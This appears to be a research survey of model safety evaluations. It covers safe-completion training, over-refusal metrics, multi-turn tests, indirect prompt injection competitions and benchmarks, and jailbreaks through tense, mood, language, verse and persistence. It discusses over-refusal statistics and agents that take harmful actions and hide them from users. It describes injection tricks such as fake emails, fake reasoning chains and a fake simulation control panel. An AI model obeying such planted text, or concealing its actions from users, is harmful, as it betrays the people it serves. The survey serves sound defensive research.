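In August 2025, OpenAI switched to a training approach it calls safe completion. It had previously trained models to either answer fully or refuse outright, depending on whether they decided the request was acceptable. That works poorly for questions that could come from either an honest or a dangerous person. Someone who asks how burglars defeat a certain type of lock may be a worried tenant or a burglar, and the model usually can't tell which, so it risks refusing the tenant or helping the burglar.

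With safe completion, training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within the safety policy. The model could tell either person which locks are weak and what to buy instead, while leaving out the technique. How much harm the answer could do, whoever receives it, then matters more than guessing the user's motives. OpenAI's metric for Astra is therefore the share of responses that contain nothing its policies disallow, whether or not the model refused.

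On this measure OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that it is both safer with harmful requests and more helpful with legitimate ones. That rules out the simplest way to raise a safety score, which is to make the model more cautious. It does not prove that Astra recognises bad intent better, because an answer that contains only safe information passes the test whoever asked for it. The distinction may not matter for most practical purposes, but it does when a dangerous user and an honest one need exactly the same detail, because no partial answer can then satisfy one without helping the other.

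The overall improvement also may not hold for every subject. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled more of the severe requests safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it also refused twice the share of harmless ones.

The comparison also depends on how a developer defines over-refusal. OpenAI compares safety with helpfulness on legitimate requests and says that Astra adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. Anthropic's over-refusal rate counts only prompts that a model declined to engage with, so a vague answer that didn't help an honest user would probably not count. Fable 5.1's score of 0% on the API is good for users, but the test is now saturated because the rate cannot fall further. Anthropic therefore cannot use it to find out whether the practical detail that lowered Fable 5.1's safety score also made the model more useful.

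Partial answers can reveal too much in the part meant to be safe, a risk that flat refusals avoid. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave more substantive refusals than Opus 4.8. It was more likely to explain what was wrong with a request and to counter extremist claims with relevant law or research. But it was also more long-winded and sometimes revealed more than it should have. When it declined to help with a campaign of coordinated fake social media posts, it explained its refusal at such length that the user could have learned how platforms usually detect such campaigns.

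Neither error rate measures whether an answer helps the user. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, thezvi objects that the company's tests on mental health and self-harm check only whether the model violated the policy. He most wants to know whether the response helped or harmed the user. A model could pass such a test by giving every distressed person the same correct, impersonal reply.

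### Longer conversations

Users can try again if their first message fails, so Anthropic also runs multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user tries to lead the model gradually towards a harmful outcome. The company's policy experts write down the user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model, Opus 4.6, plays the user. The model under test passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

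Opus 5's results on the API were broadly in line with Opus 4.8's. On child safety, the subject on which both models had a perfect score for single requests, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% of conversations and Opus 4.8 in 89%. On suicide and self-harm, where both had scored 99.28% on single messages, Opus 5 scored 69% in conversations and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The margins of error, nine and ten points, are too wide to establish that Opus 5 is better.

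The single-message and multi-turn scores measure different things, because a response can be inappropriate without facilitating harm. Anthropic also warns against comparing multi-turn scores between subjects, since each has its own grading rubric. Even so, a score of 99% on single messages doesn't predict how the model will behave in a difficult conversation.

Progress on longer conversations is uneven. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it acknowledged that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and said it was working on the problem in training. Opus 5.5, the most recent Opus model, did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion). In conversations about elections, Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately 99% of the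 time on the API, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic changed its test for influence operations between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The new version has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. It includes harmful projects broken into ordinary-looking tasks, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the simulated user reveals the deception gradually. Anthropic now counts partial help as harmful even if the model stops before completing the request. This rule is sensible because an almost finished propaganda network is nearly as useful as a finished one, but it also means results from the new test can't be compared with results from the old one.

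OpenAI tests a related difficulty with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports significant gains for Astra on every set. OpenAI built these evaluations to mimic situations in which real users' intentions are ambiguous, so the gains are better evidence of usefulness in practice than another point on a saturated test would be.

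### A small disguise

Anthropic's policy experts also read Opus 5's conversations to see what its failures had in common. In several subjects, the failures clustered in requests presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. Opus 5 was more willing to produce such content than if the user's harmful intent had been clearer.

Apparent good intentions had a similar effect. When asked to research the tactics that abusers use to groom children, Opus 5 treated the request as being about prevention and gave a detailed account that an abuser could also have used. Anthropic notes that the information is generally available and that the model refused when bad intent became more apparent later in the conversation. But it says the model should have been more careful while the user's purpose was unclear.

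Fictional framing is old and technically simple, yet it still accounts for many of the failures of a model released in July 2026. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on how harmful a request looks. Some of these cases are hard to judge, since novelists write about crime and teachers need realistic examples of fraud. Training Claude to reject every such request would increase needless refusals.

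### What developers can show with their own tests

These scores support only one of the three claims, the one about plain requests. InstructGPT mostly went along with harmful instructions in 2022. In Anthropic's 2026 chat tests, every model gave a harmless answer to more than 94% of clearly harmful requests and almost never refused harmless ones. The prompts and graders differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large change. The controlled experiments from 2022 make it reasonable to credit training with part of the change, though the system cards alone could not establish that.

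The evidence that models are still improving at handling harmful requests is much weaker. OpenAI reports gains on difficult conversations that it selected because earlier models had handled them badly, while Anthropic's most recent models score slightly lower than earlier ones on its standard test. The results are also weak evidence of how well models resist known or new attacks, because most of the prompts are not attacks. Astra's results on jailbreaks from an attacker kept out of its training are more relevant to that question.

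In all these tests, the company that trained the model also chose the subjects, wrote or selected the prompts, decided what counts as harm and picked the older models for comparison. Much of the work is now automated, which is one of thezvi's concerns about the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic has published declining scores, which is some reassurance that it does not choose its tests merely to flatter its models. But developers know these tests in advance and can train for the policies they grade against, so a good score shows that a model does what its developer prepared it to do.

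## Competitions and benchmarks for prompt injection

In a public competition, outsiders choose the attacks and win money for the ones that work. These competitions provide the best outside evidence on indirect prompt injection against agents, which are chatbots that can use tools and act for their users.

Gray Swan ran a three-week competition of this kind in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios. A US government centre for AI standards, part of NIST, worked with them on the paper.

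### Fooling the agent and its user

Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wrote the body of a fake marketing email to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Eighteen scenarios gave the agent tools such as email, fifteen involved coding, and in the other eight the agent used a graphical interface through screenshots and a mouse.

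In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked, and hid this from the user in its final reply, which an AI grader judged. Concealment matters because few people read an agent's log of actions. But requiring it means the published rates understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%.

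Other rules favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to that point, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would seldom know so much. But the attackers in the competition had only one turn to succeed, so it did not test attacks that build up over a conversation.

### What the attackers achieved

Every model failed some of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5% of about 19,600. Gray Swan hid the models' names and most models drew a similar number of attackers, so the order isn't simply a result of where people chose to spend their effort.

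These percentages are averages over beginners and experts. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so 0.5% is not the chance that a good attacker would beat Opus 4.5 on a given try. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate.

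In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) presented Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family to date. That could be true even though Gemini 2.5 Pro finished behind every rival in the competition, because the comparison was only with Google's own earlier models.

General ability did not explain the differences well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a test of hard science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between that science score and resistance. They attribute more of the difference to how each developer trains its models. That is plausible, but the competition could not test it, because nobody varied the training while keeping the rest of the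 model the same.

### From winning attacks to a benchmark

Gray Swan turned the results into a benchmark by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. This produced 2,679 attacks, which the researchers ran again on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These were much higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

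Attacks that worked on strong models carried over to weak ones far better than the reverse. The 44 attacks in the set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Developers therefore learn little about how a well-trained model will fail from attacks on a poorly trained one.

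Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no rewriting. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and offering it a fake control panel. These attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Developers who train their models separately had evidently left them with a similar weakness.

Participants also often used fake chains of thought. This strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 that the researchers identified, but it worked only 4.3% of the time. An early GPT‑Red succeeded more than 95% of the time when it used fake chains of thought against GPT‑5.1. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the human figure covers 13 models, most of them with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Still, the gap suggests that a model that resists some people's examples of an attack may not resist that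 class of attack in general.

The benchmark allows one reasonably fair comparison between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, failed on 16%. The comparison is biased against the older model because some attacks were included for having beaten it, but there were at most 369 of these (nine in each of 41 scenarios). Even if all 369 worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on about 36% of the other attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro could have failed on at most about 19% of them. Google's models had become harder to hijack, although the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training against injections.

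Like any fixed attack set, this one becomes outdated quickly, because Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which attackers beat every agent and caused a violation about once in every 25 chats. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark that came out of that work, because Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. Gray Swan responds by holding new competitions, with new scenarios, about every quarter.

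### Scores on newer attacks

Until mid-2026, developers' published results on prompt injection were hard to compare. VentureBeat described how four developers tested their models that spring. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan's older benchmark, an automated attacker and its own browser test, while OpenAI tested GPT‑5.5 on an internal set of attacks delivered through connected apps. OpenAI has since dropped that set because recent models do too well on it.

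Anthropic and OpenAI now both report results on fixed sets of attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, but they use different sets. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios, choosing attacks that worked across several models. In September, OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from the first- and second-quarter competitions. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

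| Model | 1,130 attacks (Anthropic, July 2026) | 1,810 attacks (OpenAI, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported |
| Meta Muse Spark | 16.5% | not reported |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 20.8% | not reported |
| GPT‑5.6 Terra | 30.4% | not reported |
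| GPT‑5.6 Luna | 43.9% | not reported |
| GPT‑6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |

Rates are comparable only within a column. GPT‑5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in the first column and 27.0% in the second, most likely because the attacks are different. Comparing Astra's 8.5% in the second column with Sol's rate in the first would therefore understate Astra's improvement over Sol.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 about two months after Opus 4.8, and an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds, a large improvement for such a short time. The chance of succeeding on a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. The attacks came from people outside Anthropic, and Anthropic tested Claude without its additional safeguards, so the result reflects the model's own behaviour. This is some of the better evidence that developers can make models resist attacks the developers did not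 write, although Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and does not say how closely its training attacks resemble those in the benchmark.

Opus 5 and Astra were tested on different sets of attacks, but GPT‑5.6 Sol was tested on both. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on one set, and Astra's was a little under a third of Sol's on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 would have had a lower rate than Astra on the same attacks, but only if Sol is an equally good baseline for both sets. OpenAI describes the Astra it tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so some of Astra's improvement over Sol may not come from training.

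The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's own public tracker of model safety, which launched on 1 December 2026 and includes indirect prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end, Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time. These figures don't belong in either column of the table unless Gray Swan used the same attacks, but the spread between models tested at the same time shows that training can make models resist most injections, and that some developers are not using such training or not succeeding with it.

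The tracker also provides outside support for Google's account of its own progress. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, called the model's resistance to injection world class, but complained that he could not work out what many of the scores in Google's safety report meant. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control of the findings. It also sells private testing to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. However, it published the poor result for Nvidia's model even though it had built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia.

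### Why GPT‑5.6 Sol barely moved

GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT‑Red, improved much more on the company's own test than on Gray Swan's attacks. *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model failed a sixth as often as GPT‑5.5 on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%, whereas a sixfold fall would have taken it to about 3.5%.

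Chance can't explain the difference. With 28 scenarios, each one contributes up to 3.6 percentage points to the average, so the change from 20.8% to 20.0% could easily hide a modest improvement or a slight decline, but not a sixfold change. There is also little reason to suspect Anthropic of treating a competitor's model harshly. It tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included, and OpenAI's own card reports a higher failure rate for Sol than Anthropic's card does.

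Much of the contrast arises because the two results measure different failures. OpenAI's sixfold figure is for direct injections, and all of Gray Swan's attacks are indirect. A model can resist a direct injection by learning that the developer outranks the user. To resist an indirect one, it has to use the information in an email or web page while ignoring any orders there, and a single sentence may contain both.

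OpenAI's results fit this explanation. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections, but single attempts at indirect injection succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's internal tests and 3.1% of the time on Gray Swan's set. The attacks differ, and the last two figures may be close by coincidence, but Sol does not appear to have been strong against indirect injection in either test.

GPT‑Red's indirect injections had become less successful with each recent release, and Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that Sol scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's indirect tests. But almost none of that progress appeared on Gray Swan's attacks.

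The way Gray Swan's attacks were selected may be part of the reason. The set favours attacks that work on many models, so it probably concentrates on weaknesses that many models share. GPT‑Red practised on OpenAI's own models, so training on its attacks may have fixed weaknesses that only those models had. The selection would make both GPT models look more vulnerable than they are to ordinary attacks, but it wouldn't obviously favour GPT‑5.5. Of the models it compared, Anthropic identifies only Gemini 3.1 Pro as a target when people wrote the attacks.

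The age of the attacks seems to matter too. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition, Sol resisted every one. Against newer human attacks in new scenarios, it failed a fifth of the time within 15 attempts. The old attacks had not been filtered for transferability in the same way, so this isn't a clean comparison between known and new attacks, but it does suggest that Sol's perfect record on the old attacks was a poor predictor of how well it would resist new ones.

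Astra's results make the failure look less permanent. Its failure rate was about an eighteenth of Sol's on OpenAI's internal indirect tests and a little under a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's attacks. If training caused both gains, it also helped against attacks that other people wrote, but much less. Tests with a developer's own attacker therefore probably overstate a model's real gain in resistance by a lot, and Sol's real gain was almost nothing.

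### The same model in different settings

The success of a prompt injection can depend as much on the type of task as on the model, so a good result on one type of task doesn't show that the problem is solved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported tests in which an attacker got up to 200 attempts. No attack succeeded in coding, but when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

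Even Opus 4.6's perfect coding score in February did not guarantee similar results in later tests. In the July card, Anthropic reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Given 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, Shade succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 when the model reasoned before acting and in 38 when it did not. Opus 4.8 may have been worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting injections, or the attacker or scenarios may have become harder. Against Opus 5, Shade succeeded in 13 scenarios with reasoning and 8 without.

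Rankings can also reverse from one setting to another. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks. But in Anthropic's browser test, which used attacks written by professional red-teamers, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

Reasoning before acting doesn't have a consistent effect either. It lowered the share of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding tasks from 17.44% to 7.03%, but in the browser the share was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). On the competition benchmark, the share for Kimi K2 was slightly lower with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%). Developers who report only one configuration may therefore unintentionally choose the one in which their model does better.

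Attackers can also persist through a conversation, which Gray Swan's one-turn scenarios don't test. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with longer exchanges on 15 models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate in longer exchanges rose from 3.6% to 16.2% against Opus 4.6, and from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT‑5.4. Eight of the 15 models did worse in conversations by more than 15 percentage points, but Amazon's Nova Micro did better, failing on 64.9% of single messages and 30.9% of conversations. Cisco's categories include hate speech, so some of what it calls prompt injection is jailbreaking as defined here.

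### How to read a very small failure rate

Opus 5 fails on 0.2% of single attempts in Gray Swan's set. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.998^15 ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding does not explain why this is lower than predicted, since even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2% over 15 attempts. The more likely cause is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The same effect is larger for GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose 3.1% rate on one attempt predicts about 38% over 15, compared with a measured 20.0%.

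Opus 5's graphical-interface test is an extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios and succeeded on 0.54% of them, or about 15 attempts out of 2,800. If every attempt had the same chance, at least one would have been expected to succeed in about nine of the scenarios. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded. The 0.54% average therefore doesn't describe the risk in that scenario or in the other 13. A user whose work resembles the weak scenario has far more reason to worry than the average suggests, but there is no way to tell from the test in advance which users those are.

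Zero failures need similar care. In Anthropic's browser test, the attacker got ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and none succeeded against Opus 5 with "auto mode" switched on. To find how high the true failure rate could be, suppose that a share p of all such scenarios would fail. The chance of drawing 129 in a row that don't fail is (1 − p)^129. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

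So the data are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure in up to about one scenario in 43. Attempts in the same scenario are related, so treating all 1,290 as separate trials would wrongly make the limit ten times lower.

The 2.3% limit holds only for scenarios like the ones in the test, drawn independently. Anthropic curated its 129 environments and kept them out of training, so they are a fair test of some new cases. But someone attacking a browser looks for the kind of page the collection lacks, and the 129 results can't be used to calculate a limit on that risk.

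The zero was also achieved with auto mode's two filters in place, one that inspects what the agent reads and another that can block dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 scenarios when it reasoned first and in 15 when it did not. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 were 81 and 60, so training had greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them by itself.

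### Can a model tell data from instructions?

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre argues that prompt injection stems from the way language models work, because they do not separate data from instructions. If this is right, more training can make injections less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

An older security flaw helps explain the argument. Some websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type part of a command into a box meant for a name and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

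A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts what comes next from all of them. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, but the model has only learned a tendency to follow them, as with the instruction hierarchy. A stranger can try to exploit that tendency by imitating a marker or the model's own reasoning.

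The competition offers some support for this view. Attacks that imitated the formatting of a conversation or the model's reasoning were among the most effective against both Claude and GPT models. One template also worked against nine models, which suggests that the weakness isn't confined to one company's training. Newer models can still be confused in this way. In December 2026, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers were using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica.

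Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to design the surrounding system so that untrusted text can't control what an agent does, and to limit what the agent is able to do. An agent that has no way to send email can't send a resignation letter, however persuasive the planted instruction, and this protection works even if nobody anticipated the attack. But the agent can't send legitimate replies either, which makes it less useful, since people buy agents largely to have things done for them.

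The NCSC's argument gives a reason to expect some failures but no estimate of how many, and the newer scores show that the number can differ widely between models. On the same 1,130 attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 43.9% for GPT‑5.6 Luna. Neither model has a barrier between instructions and data, so the lack of one can't explain the gap. Training is the most likely reason for much of it, although the models also differ in size and ability. Anthropic and Google have now reached low rates that the 2025 results gave little reason to expect.

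None of those scores refutes the argument either, since no model has been shown to be immune and a finite test could not show it. Whether a low rate is low enough remains in dispute, and the answer depends on what the agent can do. At 0.2% per attempt, an agent that encountered 1,000 planted instructions as strong as those in Gray Swan's set would obey about two. Real attackers usually know less about their target than the competitors did, but they can reach many agents at once, because a single instruction on a public web page may affect every agent that reads it. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but the same model would need firm limits on what it may do if it could pay invoices without asking.

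## Rephrased requests and why refusal may not carry over

Some jailbreaks change only the grammar of a request. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more likely to help when a request came as fiction or role-play. Several research teams have studied this weakness by changing the form of harmful requests but not their aim. A model that refuses because of what the user wants should refuse about as often after the change. If it refuses less often, it must have been relying partly on the wording.

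Rephrasing a request takes no technical skill, and ordinary users do it without meaning to attack the model. A model that fails when a request is rephrased has a more basic problem than one that fails only against experts.

### The past-tense gap

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned 100 harmful requests into questions about how people had done such things in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, did the rewriting, with up to 20 attempts per request. The researchers repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

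| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 attempts | Future tense, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing 20 attempts inflates the contrast, but the first rewrite alone worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests. The measured success rate also depends on the grader. With a grader based on Llama 3, the past-tense success rate was 65% for GPT-4o and only 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both still far above the rates for direct requests.

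Questions about the future got past refusals less often than questions about the past, and hardly ever on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models weren't failing on every kind of rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about the past as harmless history.

Rewriting a request sometimes changed its aim as well as its tense. A request to write a propaganda post can become a question about how people wrote such posts, and the answer is less useful to a propagandist. Similarly, the researchers noticed that OpenAI's o1 models sometimes gave general information about writing an article instead of the article itself. Some of the answers counted as successes were therefore less harmful than an answer to the original request would have been.

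GPT-4o resisted an older attack far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The attack, published in 2023, generates strings of characters that often defeat refusal when a user adds them to a request. Strings generated against another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o. By the same grader, putting requests in the past tense succeeded on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A tester who had only the older attack would have concluded that OpenAI had almost solved the problem. R2D2, an open model trained to resist the older attack's strings, did worst on the past tense, although it was also the weakest on direct requests.

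Andriushchenko and Flammarion closed the gap with little data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a one-line refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. With refusals at 2% of the data, over-refusal was 6%, but the attack still succeeded for 24% of requests.

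Both sides of the wider argument can use this result. The model learned from 50 requests to refuse past-tense versions of 50 others, so training had taught it something more general than a list of forbidden sentences. But it learned this only after researchers had found the gap and written examples of it. OpenAI's own training had not prepared GPT-4o for a change of tense. The experiment also tested only the past tense, so it can't show whether the retrained model handled other forms any better.

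### Later models and other grammatical forms

The gap was still there more than a year later. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) put 60 harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and in Hausa, a West African language. The models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of the requests in the present tense, 84.4% in the past tense and 42.8% in the future tense. All three gave more unsafe answers in the past tense than in the present.

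These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, and they are a poor guide to how the models handle the most dangerous requests. The 60 requests covered milder wrongdoing, such as cheating in exams and tampering with utility meters, and the models answered most of them even when they were phrased in the present tense. A teacher might reasonably ask how students used to cheat, so some of the past-tense answers counted as failures may be defensible. But when two experts checked a sample of the automatic grades, most of the errors they found were harmful answers that the grader had missed.

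Said and Sani cite work from 2023 in which translating requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. In their own results two years later, Claude Opus 4.5 answered safely somewhat more often in Hausa (44.6%) than in English (37.1%), while GPT-5.1 did so much less often in Hausa (30.8%) than in English (45.4%). They suspect that developers had used the earlier findings in training. If so, that training worked much better for some models than for others.

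Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found that the past tense is one case of a wider problem. They took 100 harmful requests phrased as orders, rewrote each in seven other forms, including questions, passive sentences and conditionals, and collected ten answers to each version from 16 open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The conditional was the worst form for every model, raising the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with a plain order. Larger models did not consistently have a smaller gap, and in three of the eight model families the larger model's gap was wider.

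The cause was probably the training data. Klerings and colleagues found far more orders than other kinds of sentence in three public datasets that developers use to turn text predictors into chatbots. When they trained the model on more varied sentences, the worst-case success rate fell from 85% to 8% with no loss of general ability. This is strong evidence that developers can repair a whole family of known weaknesses at once. It would also support the claim about new attacks if the model improved on forms missing from the added data.

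### Requests in verse

Rewriting a request as a poem changes much more than its grammar. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems that each ended in a harmful instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, Claude Opus 4.1 to seven, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

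Twenty handmade poems are a small sample, and their success may partly reflect the skill of the people who wrote them. A larger experiment better measures the effect of verse itself. The researchers had the model DeepSeek R1 turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into poems, then compared the answers to the poems with the answers to the originals. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the prose requests to 43.1% for the poems.

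Developers varied widely around that average. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. The developer predicted a model's weakness better than the model's size did. Bisconti and colleagues call the weakness systemic, which fits most of the models they tested, but OpenAI and Anthropic had largely avoided it on the automatically written poems.

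Training probably accounts for much of that resistance. Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default safety settings, so filters may have helped some models. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can run without the company's own filters, was also resistant: its rate rose only from 0.8% to 8.9%. If OpenAI did not include verse in its training, this is good evidence that refusal can carry over to a form the developer never prepared for.

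Two findings qualify the good results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 9.7% of the machine-written poems but 45% of the human-written ones. The two sets covered different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but a low score on machine-written verse doesn't guarantee resistance to a person who writes well. Small models also did better than large ones from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%). Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, in which case their safety would disappear as they became more capable.

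Some of the same researchers later looked for the feature of poetry that leads models to give unsafe answers. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested one open model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of requests in prose and 46.9% in verse. They took 30 pairs of requests, removed poetic devices such as rhyme from the poems one at a time, and added them to the prose, but found that no single device was decisive.

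Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven, the rewriter had replaced an alarming term with a milder synonym to make the rhyme. When the researchers put the alarming terms into the poems and took them out of the prose, the model's decisions changed, so part of the "poetry effect" comes from word choice. The researchers also cite follow-up work in which folktales succeeded slightly more often than poems, so verse isn't essential.

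### Asking again and again

A user can also persist with the same aim. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a separate classifier judged every reply.

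The table shows the share of replies that the classifier judged safe. In the long conversations, each model replied 51 times.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
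| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

About 70% of each decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a test of ordinary length would have detected most of it, while a test of single messages would have detected none.

Salmani and Lewis generated 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, so the rates are precise for the two requests they tested but may not hold for other harmful requests. The models were also fairly small, and the single classifier may have scored later replies more harshly because of the hostile conversation around them.

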